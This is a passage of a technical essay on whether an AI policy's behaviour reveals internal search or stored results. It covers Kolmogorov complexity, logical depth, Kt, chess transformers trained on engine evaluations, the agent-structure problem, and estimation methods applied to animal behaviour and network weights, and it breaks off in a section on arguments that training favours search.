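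Antunes and colleagues also define a version of K^t that suits single decisions. A program p can directly look up any part of a stored string r. Given any position i, p must produce the i-th bit of x within t steps. The measure adds the lengths of p and r, so stored answers still count at their full length. For the robot, with 2,000 bits each, A meets a limit of 2^5 steps per decision and B meets a limit of 2^15. C needs over two million bits whatever the limit.

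This definition limits the time for the slowest decision, whereas a limit on the whole table in effect limits the average. The difference matters for programs that compute some answers and store others. If B's program stores half its answers, the average time falls by half, but a robot that meets one of the other patterns still waits 2^15 steps. That is too slow under a limit of 2^10 steps for every decision, so B has to store every answer unless a better algorithm exists. If B does store every answer, the gap is the full 2,095,000 bits.

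The average also depends on how often each situation arises, whereas the whole-table limit gives every pattern of doors the same weight. If 1,000 patterns made up 90 percent of those the robot met, the program could store actions for just those 1,000. Naming the patterns would take up to 20,000 bits and recording their actions another 2,000, and the average time would fall from 32,768 steps to about 3,300. A policy can therefore have a low average time and still search at length in unusual situations. For finding hidden computation, the limit on every decision seems the better choice, and it also suits networks whose forward pass takes the same time for every input.

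A theorem by Antunes and colleagues relates an algorithm's average running time to the depth of its inputs, rather than the depth of the policy. It weights each input x by 2^−K^t(x), so inputs with short, fast descriptions are the most likely. An algorithm then runs in polynomial time on average exactly when its time on each input is at most exponential in the sum of the input's depth, K^t(x) − K(x), and the logarithm of its length. An algorithm that is fast on average can therefore be very slow only on deep inputs. The theorem describes what happens as inputs get longer, so it is of little use for a robot whose situations are all 20 bits long.

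The weighting of time can also change the comparison. Fortnow describes a measure by Eric Allender that works one bit at a time and adds the number of steps itself instead of its logarithm. On this measure A scores at most 2,000 + 32 = 2,032 and B at most 2,000 + 32,768 = 34,768. The difference between these bounds is more than 32,000, compared with ten bits under Levin's measure. Storing the table gives the lower score once a search takes more than about two million steps per decision, whereas with Levin's logarithm that would never happen in practice. Neither weighting is based on the robot or the maze, and the curve does not need one.

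### Much computation without search

If K^t is much larger than K, every program that produces the policy within the time limit is much longer than the shortest program that produces it. Any short program for the policy must therefore run longer than the limit. As with logical depth, the program may spend that time on computation other than comparing plans.

A *hash function* scrambles its input so that nobody knows how to predict the output without computing it. Suppose a fourth robot takes the pattern of doors, applies a hash function 1,024 times in a row at 32 steps each, and uses the last two bits of the result as its direction. If its shortest program is also 2,000 bits long, it matches B on every measure in this section. It takes 2^15 steps per decision, its Kt is at most 2,035, and its curve has the same upper bounds as B's. Yet this robot never compares plans and would leave the maze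 only by luck. The comparison assumes that repeated hashing has no shortcut. Nobody has proved this, but the figures for B depend on the same kind of assumption.

A useful policy can also be deep without search. Suppose a complicated mechanism opens and closes the doors. The robot makes one long prediction by simulating the mechanism for a thousand ticks, then heads for whichever door will be open at that point. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* discusses a link between logical depth and processes whose later states nobody can compute much faster than by going through all the earlier ones. If the doors work like that, the robot's actions may be as deep as any produced by search. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) applies a similar idea to physical systems, which can be deep without choosing anything. It defines a system's depth as the length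 of the shortest parallel computation that constructs a typical state from simple starting conditions.

Hard search problems have deep answers. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows how to efficiently find an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, whenever at least one such assignment has very low depth. If a formula is hard to solve, all its solutions must be deeper than that. So depth can rule out some easy explanations of a good answer, but it cannot show that search is the right explanation.

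A measure that compares how hard an answer is to find with how hard it is to check might come closer. Factoring a large number is slow, but multiplying the proposed factors to check them is quick. The obvious way to check the end of a hash chain, however, is to compute the chain again. Antunes and colleagues define *distinguishing computational depth* as K^t(x) minus the length of the shortest program that accepts x and rejects every other string within its own time limit. This depth is large for strings that are easier to recognise than to produce.

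B's search would probably not stand out on this measure either. The action table records only the first move of the best plan, and checking that "north" is right means comparing the best plan that starts north with all the plans that start in other directions. That takes about as long as the original search. A policy that printed its entire route to the exit would be easier to check if the route did not have to be the shortest.

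## Stored results: a deep policy run by a shallow network

A robot that reads behaviour B from a stored table makes the same moves as a robot that searches for them. The depth of the behaviour is 2^35 steps in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which robot we have. The robots differ in their programs and in the computation they run for each decision.

| Robot | Depth of the behaviour | Depth of the stored program | Steps per decision |
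|---|---|---|---|
| searches | 2^35 | about 2,000, the time to print it | 2^15 |
| reads a table | 2^35 | about 2^35 | a few |

The searching robot carries a shallow program and does a lot of work at each junction. The other robot does hardly any, because its deep program includes a table that somebody filled by running a million searches before the robot entered the maze. The table is *stored work*: results of earlier computation that a system keeps to avoid repeating it. A trained network keeps such results in its weights.

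Running a network on every situation turns its weights into an action table. By Bennett's slow growth law, if that run is quick and the table is deep, the weights must already be nearly as deep as the table. But large networks are not quick in this sense. One chess network discussed below performs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per position, about 232,000 times the 32,768 steps of B's search. A single forward pass has enough operations for the search, although the search must also fit within the network's serial depth, the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. The weights could therefore contain the table, the search or some mixture.

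### Work from a given starting state

Logical depth assumes that every program starts from nothing, so it is hard to apply to a system that has already learned something. Bennett uses one machine both to measure description lengths and to do the computation. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag uses a fixed universal machine to measure description lengths and has the system under evaluation do the computation. The system starts in a state r, which for a chess engine includes its program and opening book. It receives a task and at most λ symbols of extra input, such as a hint.

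- *Least work* is the smallest amount of work with which the system, starting from r, can reach a required level of performance using at most λ symbols of extra input.
- *Depth* is the least work when λ equals the length of the shortest description of an acceptable answer on the universal machine, plus a margin s.
- *Grasp* is the set of performance levels the system can reach within a given amount of work, for a fixed λ.
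- *Work-bounded complexity* is the length of the shortest extra input with which the system reaches the required level within a given amount of work.

If the system is the universal machine itself, with nothing stored and only one acceptable answer, depth becomes Bennett's logical depth and work-bounded complexity becomes K^t.

These quantities are easy to calculate for Sunehag's search for a hidden string, where each bit of the hint halves the number of candidates. For a 20-bit string, the procedure needs up to 2^20 = 1,048,576 tests without a hint and at most 1,024 with a ten-bit hint. Its work-bounded complexity for a budget of w tests is 20 − ⌊log₂ w⌋ bits, where the brackets mean rounding down. A budget of 1,000 tests therefore requires an 11-bit hint.

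Suppose the system found the first ten bits earlier and kept them in its state. It then needs only 1,024 tests, even without a hint. Sunehag calls retained information *work-reducing information* if it lowers the least work needed while everything else stays fixed. We measure its contribution by comparing two states that differ only in that information, such as a chess engine with and without its opening book.

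This is informative only if the allowance for extra input is small. On an ordinary machine, even a very short program takes more than 20 bits, so an input as long as the shortest description could contain the answer. The robot's actions raise the same problem because each is only two bits long. It is better to allow no extra input and measure how much work each decision takes from the robot's current state. The searching robot then takes 32,768 steps per decision, and the robot with the table takes a few.

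Filling the table took 2^35 steps and saves almost 2^15 steps per decision, so the savings match the initial computation after about 2^20 decisions, or one for every situation. Sunehag treats this initial computation separately. *Acquisition depth* is the depth of the task of producing a state with the required capability, and it can be high even if using the capability afterwards takes little computation.

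Stored work doesn't have to take up much space. Sunehag considers a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, every cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and becomes 0 if the sum is even or 1 if it is odd. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, such as 1,024, the intermediate terms cancel and the answer depends only on two cells of the starting row. A program of fixed length can therefore scan the row and add those two values. Discovering this shortcut took effort, but the depth of the answers doesn't reflect that effort, because the shortcut is itself a short, fast program.

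### Chess search absorbed into weights

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trains a chess policy on the results of searches done in advance. The team took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, about 8,864 days of computation for a single engine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the evaluations. Their largest network has 270 million weights. To choose a move, the policy runs the network once for each legal move and takes the one with the highest predicted value. No program outside the network looks further ahead.

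The policy reached a rating of 2,299 in a tournament among engines and networks, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. By the usual Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 91 percent of the points between them. Against people in fast games on Lichess, the policy reached 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) reject that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because ratings depend on the pool of opponents and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

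The network is too small to store its training data as a plain table. Even at 32 bits per weight, it holds 8.6 billion bits, about half a bit per evaluation, whereas storing one of the 128 levels it predicts takes seven bits without compression. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the starting positions appeared in its training data. The network must have learned regularities that apply to new positions. These could be rules for judging a position or steps of a search, and the playing results are consistent with either.

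Later networks get similar results from much less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million weights on games in which the engine Leela Chess Zero searched 600 positions per move. The network learned to predict how the engine had divided its search among the available moves. It reached a rating of 2,374 using a single forward pass of 7.6 billion operations per move. By their estimate, the older policy, rated 2,299, needs 427 billion operations per move, about 56 times as many. A policy that uses more operations during play therefore doesn't necessarily make better use of a search.

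The weights can also contain search results that don't show in the chosen moves. Miłosz and colleagues found that a network of this type ranks the correct move second in 71 percent of the puzzles it gets wrong. They trained the network further by having it play itself without search, and after about two thousand training steps its accuracy on puzzles with a forced mate in four had risen from 77 to 81 percent. The gains came only from puzzles where the original network had given the solution a probability above about 5 percent, so much of the improvement came from promoting moves that the network already favoured.

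Training does not capture everything that search can add. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network is rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search adds only 137 points, so most of the gain comes from smaller searches, and training had not captured that gain either. These ratings use a different scale from the ones above.

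Changing the game can also distinguish stored results from a fresh search. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-weight network to choose Stockfish's best move and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of a searching engine. The network came third of six at ordinary chess. It fell to fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and came last at Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. It still made legal moves about 96 percent of the time in Horde, so the problem was mostly the quality of its moves.

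This drop resembles the failure of the robot whose table is out of date because somebody has moved a wall. But a network with an internal search could get worse too, if it evaluated the positions it reached using what it had learned from ordinary chess. The drop also depends on the opponent. On Lichess the same network had almost equal ratings at ordinary chess and Chess960, which Mészáros and colleagues attribute to human players also relying on patterns and memorised openings.

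### Using a language model as the reference machine

Sunehag measures descriptions with one universal machine, so that the same standard applies to different systems. *The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) instead uses a language model as the reference machine. If the model gives an answer immediately with probability P, the answer's complexity is −log₂ P, so an answer with probability 1/1,024 has a complexity of ten bits.

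Many models write intermediate reasoning before they answer. Pass charges for this reasoning in the same way as Levin's Kt charges for time. For one line of reasoning H and an answer z, the complexity is

min over t of { −log₂ P(z after the first t tokens of H) + log₂ cost(t) },

where a token is a word or part of a word. Pass takes the median over many lines of reasoning, and defines the value of a prompt as the amount by which it lowers this median. For example, suppose a model typically does best by reasoning at a cost of 64 units and then has a 1/1,024 chance of giving the required answer. The complexity is 6 + 10 = 16 bits. If a hint reduces the cost to 16 units and raises the chance to 1/4, the complexity falls to 4 + 2 = 6 bits. The hint is worth ten bits, so without it the answer costs 2^10 = 1,024 times as much to reproduce.

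Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this quantity is practical to estimate, because the first term can be computed from the model's own probabilities. If the model is run 64 times with the prompt and 64 times without it, then by Pass's theorem both estimated medians lie between the true 30th and 70th percentiles with a probability of at least 97 percent. Pass tried the method on twelve school mathematics problems, giving a small model the first step of each solution as a hint. In six problems, the hint had positive value at all three percentiles examined. In five of those six, the hint made the model less likely to answer correctly right away and helped only after the model had reasoned further.

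Pass's measure doesn't count what the weights contain. An answer has low complexity if the model gives it a high probability straight away, whether the model memorised it or worked it out by a long computation inside a single forward pass. The measure can show that a prompt reduces the written reasoning a model needs, but the two robots would get the same score if each produced its action with certainty in one pass.

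### From behaviour to structure

The robot with the table is a simple counterexample to the idea that anything that acts as if it searches must contain a search. Researchers have asked whether the idea holds under stronger conditions. *Agent structure problem*, a short reference page, describes the conjecture that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure, and mentions Scott Garrabrant's 2019 post about it.

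johnswentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, sets out what a proof would have to establish. The starting point is a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states. The desired conclusion is that it very likely has an internal model of the world and a search process. The search process need not list possible actions, but it must be a distinct part of the system that takes in a problem and returns a plan. Proving only that the system behaves as though it had such a part earns "no credit".

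In the comments, Alex Flint gives the example of a computer running a script that exploits a security flaw to take over other machines. The computer has a large effect at a distance without a world model or a plan. Adam Jermyn replies that the script fails once somebody fixes the flaw, so it does not steer robustly. Eigil Rischel adds that the person who wrote the script did have a world model. As with the table, somebody did the planning earlier and stored the result.

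One way to exclude tables is to limit the length of the program. In the essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood counts as a lookup table any program that stores a representation of each input and output and searches the list for a match. Suppose the list has N entries in total, and the i-th distinct entry occurs nᵢ times. However cleverly we encode the entries, they need at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ)

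bits, where the sum runs over the distinct entries. The table grows with every situation it has to cover, while a program that computes the answers stays the same length. If a program answers correctly in more situations than a table of its length could hold, it is not a table.

For the robot, we assume that the four directions are equally common. A list of 175 situations and their actions has 350 entries. Each situation takes about 8.45 bits and each action takes three, so the whole list takes just over 2,000 bits. By this count, a 2,000-bit program that acts correctly in 175 situations is too small to be a lookup table.

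The bound is too strict, however, because a table doesn't have to store its inputs. The robot's full action table omits them and takes only 2,097,152 bits, while the formula gives 25,165,824, twelve times as many. Counting only the outputs is safer. At two bits per action, a 2,000-bit table can cover 1,000 situations, so the program has to get more than 1,000 right, which is still less than 0.1% of the robot's situations.

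Even with this correction, the argument does not distinguish a rule from a search. Behaviours A and B both have 2,000-bit programs that pass the test. A large collection of rules can pass it too. For example, 1,000 rules of 50 bits each, each covering about a thousand situations, would handle the whole maze in 50,000 bits, about 2 percent of the length of the table. Commenters on the essay also raise mixed cases, in which a program first simplifies the input by calculation and then looks up the answer. Harwood replies with the example of a program that calculates the last digit of a number and then looks up its square in a ten-row table, and accepts this as computing the function because the program has captured something general about it.

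Trained networks can also store far more than the robot's 2,000-bit programs. The 270-million-weight chess network could store about 4,000 copies of the robot's entire action table, so its size would not rule out a table for this maze. The counting argument is useful only when there are far more situations than the weights can store, as in chess.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* removes the limit on length and lets the environment keep growing instead. The essay draws on Alex Altair's formal version of the agent structure problem and considers policies that run on a machine with a fixed number of internal states. A finite table eventually runs out of entries and must fall back on a default action, so a policy can't be a table if its total success grows faster than that of every policy that always takes the same action. The essay proves that a machine running such a policy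 must contain at least two distinct loops, which allow it to treat infinitely many histories alike. This is a conclusion about structure drawn from behaviour, but it is weak, because a machine that only tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of zeros also has such loops and doesn't plan anything.

### The fixed cost of a forward pass

If behaviour cannot distinguish a search from stored answers, counting the operations in a forward pass doesn't help, because a standard network does the same arithmetic on every input of a given size. Monroe and colleagues' network performs 7.6 billion operations whether the position contains an obvious checkmate or a difficult endgame. A policy can still vary its total computation by running the network more times, as Ruoss and colleagues' policy does when there are more legal moves, or as a language model does when it writes a longer answer.

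Suppose two networks have the same architecture, but the weights of one carry out B's search and those of the other store B's table. Both execute the same number of operations per decision, so Sunehag's least work is also the same for both if we count every operation. The framework lets the evaluator choose which operations to count, and here the count has to exclude those that make no difference, such as multiplying by a weight of zero or computing a number that no later layer uses. For a trained network, "expensive" must therefore refer to the amount of computation that affects the answer.

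We can find out which computation affects the answer by altering an intermediate result and checking whether the action changes. Sunehag proposes a similar test for stored components, which replaces the component with a valid alternative and compares the two runs. Such tests can miss a result the network needs if the network computes it twice and can use either copy, because altering one copy changes nothing. They can also make an unnecessary calculation look necessary. For example, a network could add the output of a long hash calculation to some number and later subtract a second copy of that output, so altering either copy alone would change the answer.

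We could instead ask for the smallest computation that gives the same answers as the network. This excludes the useless hash calculation, but the smallest computation may just read the answers from a table, so we also need to limit how much the replacement may store. For behaviour B, the replacement needs 32,768 steps per decision if it may store 2,000 bits, but only a few if it may store just over two million.

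## What can be computed or estimated

In the running example, we stipulated the lengths and running times of the shortest programs. For a real policy, someone would have to find them, and there is no general method for computing K or logical depth.

### Why no algorithm computes K or logical depth

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. Running all programs in order of length until one prints x can get stuck, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell which. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives a proof that rules out every other method too. Suppose a 10,000-bit algorithm could compute K. Then a program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. This program contains only the algorithm, the number one million (20 bits) and a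 short loop, so it is little more than 10,000 bits long. But by the definition of K, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the algorithm cannot exist.

We can still approach K from above. We run every program no longer than the print program for t steps, and take the length of the shortest one that prints x as our estimate. The estimate falls as t grows and eventually reaches K(x), but we can't tell when it has. Vitányi shows that for any fixed t, the estimate is too high for infinitely many strings. No algorithm can approach K from below, because running it alongside the first one until the two estimates met would compute K.

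Gregory Chaitin applied the same paradox to proofs. A program can search all the proofs in a system of axioms for one showing that a particular string has a complexity above two million bits, and then print that string. If the proof checker is 10,000 bits long, the whole program is again little more than 10,000 bits, which is too short to print a string that complex, so a sound system contains no such proof. Nearly all of the robot's possible action tables have a complexity above two million bits, but nobody could prove this about any particular table from those axioms.

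Logical depth is uncomputable for the same reason. If we knew the depth of x at significance s, we could run all programs for that many steps. At least one program within s bits of the shortest would print x in that time, so the length of the shortest program that did would be within s bits of K(x). The paradox rules out computing even this approximation, since an error of s bits only lowers the million in the example by s.

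### Kt and exhaustive search

The paradox does not arise for Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of running time to program length. A program that looks for the first string with a Kt of at least m must check about 2^m strings, and this running time alone adds m bits to the program's own total. Levin's universal search computes Kt, because x first appears in round Kt(x). But for behaviour A, that is round 2,025, which can take 2^2,025 steps, a 610-digit number.

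Complexity theorists study this difficulty through MKtP, the problem of deciding whether Kt(x) is at most s, given a string x and a number s. Exhaustive search solves it in time exponential in the length of x, but it is an open question whether any algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) still described proving that none can as a "longstanding open problem", and the survey of learning and compression by Goldberg and colleagues also describes it as open. The following month, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP. That result concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, and it does not settle MKtP.

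The lower bounds proved so far for Kt are far below exponential. Brandt rules out linear time, and also quadratic time on random-access machines, which can reach any memory cell directly, as ordinary computers do. The robot's table has n = 2^21 bits, so n² is 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion steps, which one processor core could do in roughly an hour. These bounds limit how slowly the time can grow with n and don't determine the time for any one table, but they are far below 2^2,025. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues did prove an exponential bound for a variant of Kt in which programs may try many guesses at once and need only one to succeed.

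Even a fast algorithm for MKtP would only output yes or no. We would need a policy's short program to check whether it compares plans.

### One-way functions

K^t, the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, is also computable by exhaustive search. We can check a proposed program by running it for t steps, so K^t would be easy to compute if P = NP. But Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2025), in *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain that nobody has shown the problem to be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shuichi Hirahara has proved NP-hardness for a version in which some bits of x are left blank and the program may fill them in any way. This version arguably suits policies better, because a policy's table has blanks wherever a situation never occurs or two actions are equally good.

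In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is mildly hard on average. A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs, and most encryption depends on such functions. *Mildly hard on average* means that for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t(x) wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings x, once n is large enough. The theorem holds, for example, for any polynomial time limit of at least 1.1n steps.

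One half of the proof starts from a function that takes a number ℓ and an ℓ-bit program, runs the program for t steps, and returns ℓ together with the output. Anyone who could invert this function could find K^t(x) by using the inverter to look for a one-bit program that prints x, then a two-bit program, and so on until it finds one. Random programs print each string almost as often as coin tosses produce it, or more often, so an inverter that works for most random programs would also work for most random strings. If K^t is mildly hard to compute, the function must be hard to invert at least some of the time, and a standard construction strengthens it into a one-way function.

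For the other half, cryptographers can use a one-way function to build *pseudorandom* strings, which have short, fast programs, but no efficient test can distinguish them from coin tosses. An efficient algorithm that computed K^t accurately could distinguish them.

Nobody has publicly proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would imply P ≠ NP, and P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about secret solutions.

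The theorem has little direct bearing on trained networks because it averages over uniformly random strings, which for the robot are tables like C's. An algorithm that always answered with the table's length would be right to within a few dozen bits almost every time, so the hard part is getting the exact value. Highly compressible tables like A's and B's are so rare that an algorithm could compute K^t for almost all strings and still fail on every useful policy. Conversely, K^t could be hard to compute on average even if an easy method existed for the policies that training produces.

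The algorithms in the theorem also receive only x, whereas an investigator can read a network's weights. If one-way functions exist, someone could build a robot whose actions no efficient test could distinguish from coin tosses, even though a fast program generates them from a short key. The weights of a network that computed these actions would have to contain the key in some form. The existence of such a policy would limit what any efficient method could infer from behaviour alone, though there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce one. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the theory does not yet provide guarantees for actual language models.

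### Proving a policy cheap or expensive

Suppose we suspect that behaviour B needs a long search, and somebody produces the 5,000-bit set of rules imagined earlier, which is meant to give the same actions in 2^27 steps instead of 2^35. We can run both programs on all 1,048,576 patterns of doors. If they agree on every pattern, we have proved that B can be computed in 2^27 steps with 5,000 bits of stored rules, however those rules were found.

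To prove that B is expensive, we would have to show that no program of up to 5,000 bits prints the table within 2^27 steps. Unlike a large lower bound on K, this is provable in principle, because we could run each program for 2^27 steps and then stop it. But the number of such programs has about 1,500 digits, so in practice we can only search for a fast equivalent. Failing to find one is weak evidence that B is expensive, unless our method would probably have found one if it existed.

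The equivalent program has to be short as well as fast, because a lookup table can compute any policy quickly. A trained network's weights and the code that runs them are a program for its policy, so their total length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. A network that makes the same choices with fewer weights, or by reusing one block of weights many times, lowers this bound.

Nobody can check every chess position, so we cannot prove even that a policy takes little computation unless we can analyse the two programs mathematically. If two policies agree on 300,000 randomly drawn positions, we can be 95 percent confident that they differ on fewer than one in 100,000 positions drawn the same way. But they could still differ on the rare positions where the original network searches at length.

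### Compressors and decompression time

Exact values can't be computed, so researchers use estimates. The simplest estimate of K is the size of a compressed file, which is an upper bound once we add the length of the decompressor. Vitányi considers this reasonable for natural data, assuming the data contain no complicated mathematical constructs such as the digits of π. He also cites a method which guarantees that, if the data come from a known class of models, the probability of an error larger than k bits falls exponentially with k.

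A trained policy may violate the first assumption. An ordinary compressor can miss the regularity in a search's output, so it might hardly shrink B's table, even though a 2,000-bit program prints that table.

The corresponding estimate of logical depth is *decompression time*, the time it takes to restore the object from a compressed file. This fits the definition only if the compressed file is close to the shortest program. Common decompressors copy earlier passages and look up codes, so their running time is roughly proportional to the output's length. For B's table, the measured time would be a small multiple of 2^21 steps, not 2^35. An ordinary compressor will therefore usually miss the short, slow programs that make an object deep.

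### Counting the output of small Turing machines

The *coding theorem method* estimates K by counting. If we feed a universal machine random bits as its program, it prints x with probability

m(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x. Levin's coding theorem states that K(x) equals −log₂ m(x) up to a constant, on machines where no program is the beginning of another. To estimate m(x), researchers run a vast number of small Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers, and count how often each string comes out. A string printed by one in 256 of the machines that stop gets a complexity of 8 bits. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) uses more than 25 trillion machines with five internal states and two symbols, which is enough to cover every string of up to 11 bits and most strings of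 12 to 16 bits.

The *block decomposition method* handles longer objects by cutting them into small blocks. It adds the estimated complexities of the distinct blocks, plus log₂ n for each block that occurs n times. If an 8-bit block occurs 1,024 times, it contributes 8 + 10 = 18 bits instead of 8,192.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures*, defend the counting method by showing that its values agree with the number of instructions in the machines that print each string. They call the estimates "stable and meaningful". Vitányi objects that the constant in the coding theorem is much larger than 100 bits, while the estimated complexities are below about 20, so the constant could outweigh them. He concludes that the method is only suggestive and that nobody can prove it correct as it stands.

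The choice of machine is a related problem. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), which extends the method to grids, acknowledges that changing the machine can shift complexities by an arbitrarily large constant. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) instead presents the estimate as a kind of average over random machines. That may make the estimate less arbitrary, but an average over small machines is still not K.

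For policies, the small size of the machines is a more basic limitation. There are about 22^10 machines with five states and two symbols, so specifying one takes less than 45 bits. None of them could hold B's 2,000-bit search. Cutting the table into blocks doesn't help, because the search program produces the whole table, whose structure need not show up in 16-bit pieces. The method could well give B's table nearly the same score as C's.

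### Ants, flies and rats

Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, applied these estimates to recorded animal behaviour. They estimated a string's logical depth as the running time of the smallest Turing machine that printed it, from a sample of 2,836 billion machines. As a check, they compared estimated depth with estimated K for strings of up to 12 bits. Depth was lower at both ends of the K scale, as the theory predicts for simple and random strings. Estimates of K from ordinary compressors did not show this pattern.

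In the ant experiment, a scout found syrup in a maze with two to six forks and then met the foragers from its colony. Earlier researchers had timed these meetings and suggested that regular routes took less time to communicate. Zenil and colleagues wrote each route as a string, with 0 for a right turn and 1 for a left turn, and compared its estimated complexity with how long the meeting lasted. Over 15 routes, they report a correlation of 0.82 for K and 0.75 for depth, compared with 0.62 for Shannon entropy, which depends on how often each symbol occurs.

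| Route | Mean time (seconds) | Estimated K | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 69 | 6 | 3 |
| 1011 | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| 000000 | 88 | 5 | 7 |
| 101010 | 130 | 8 | 7 |
| 101101 | 200 | 8 | 7 |
| 001000 | 220 | 7 | 7 |

The depth figures depend only on the number of turns. In the full set of 15, every route with six turns has depth 7, whether the ants took 88 seconds or 220. Using the logarithm of the times reproduces the reported correlation of 0.82 for K but gives only 0.68 for depth, which is no better than the number of turns alone. The ant data therefore provide no evidence that the depth estimate measures computation. The estimate of K does carry some extra information, since it separates 000000 from the irregular six-turn routes.

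The fruit-fly data are the left and right turns attempted by tethered flies in a flight simulator, recorded for up to 30 minutes. Flies in a featureless white arena produced the least random sequences and had the highest median depth of three groups. Zenil and colleagues take this as a sign that an algorithmic process generates the turns. In the third experiment, 12 rats chose between two holes and received a reward when a computer opponent failed to predict the choice. Estimated depth rose from the first opponent to the second, then fell against the third and strongest of the three, when the rats' choices looked random.

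The rats show why low depth is ambiguous. Zenil and colleagues suggest that a rat may have to keep track of its recent choices to seem random, which takes some computation. But if the result appears random when measured with small Turing machines, the method will score it as shallow. These strings also record only what an animal did in the situations it met, which is a small part of its policy.

### Network weights

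In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (May 2026), Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues applied the block method to neural networks. They rounded each weight to a whole number, usually of eight bits, then put the most significant bit of every weight in one grid, the next bit in another, and so on. They cut each grid into 4 × 4 blocks, added up the complexity estimates, and divided the total by the total for random data of the same size. A ratio near 100 percent means the method finds no structure in the weights.

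The ratio fell as networks learned. For image classifiers with 0.6 to 13.7 million weights, more training data raised accuracy and lowered the ratio, but the ratio rose again when a network began to overfit its training examples. A network learning arithmetic modulo 97 fitted its training examples within a few passes but needed about 1,000 to generalise to new ones. Its ratio stayed high until it generalised, then fell. Across 100 ready-made image networks, the structure was concentrated in the most significant bits, and the lowest bits looked random.

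The size of the effect is unclear. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues write that their largest classifier's complexity fell to about 5 percent of its initial value, but elsewhere they report ratios of 95.5 and 96.4 percent for trained networks with about 86 percent accuracy. These figures suggest very different amounts of compression, though the set-ups may differ.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also discuss *saturation*. There are only 65,536 different 4 × 4 blocks of bits, and a grid for 13.7 million weights contains about 856,000 blocks. If the bits are random, practically every possible block appears, so a larger network only increases the counts. Doubling its size then raises the estimate by one bit per distinct block, or 65,536 bits for each grid, while the grid gains 13.7 million random bits. Treating the grids separately reduces this problem but ignores any patterns they share, which Bakhtiarifard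 and colleagues acknowledge can make the estimate too high.

The starting point is also less complex than they assume. They describe untrained weights as highly complex because the weights are random, but a pseudorandom generator usually produces them from a short seed. A few kilobytes of code can then print all the initial weights quickly, so their true K and K^t are tiny. A program that reproduces the trained weights would probably have to be much longer, because those weights also depend on the training data. Training may therefore raise the true complexity of the weights while the estimate falls. The estimate detects local regularity, which may still be useful for deciding how many bits per weight to keep.

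The estimate also applies to the weights rather than the policy. Reordering a layer's neurons along with their connections rearranges the grids but leaves every action unchanged. The method does not measure running time either, so even a perfect version could not distinguish behaviour A from behaviour B.

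## Whether training favours short, slow policies

The available estimates cannot distinguish a rule from a search, so it helps to know which one training is more likely to produce. If training strongly favoured short programs, internal search would be a likely explanation of complicated good behaviour even without measurements. We would need stronger evidence for search if training favoured fast programs instead.

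### The compression argument

Some tasks need a very complicated policy, but training tends to select simpler models. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this combination favours search, because a model that searches only has to contain a method for finding good actions, not the actions themselves. In their example, a list of every turn through one long maze takes many bits, but a general path-finding program is fairly short. Training that favoured short programs strongly enough might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it was trained on only one.

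They also argue that varied tasks favour search. In their model, one bit of optimization halves the set of candidates. Training can supply P bits in total, and the task has N instances that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that does x bits of search per instance uses up f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each instance then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

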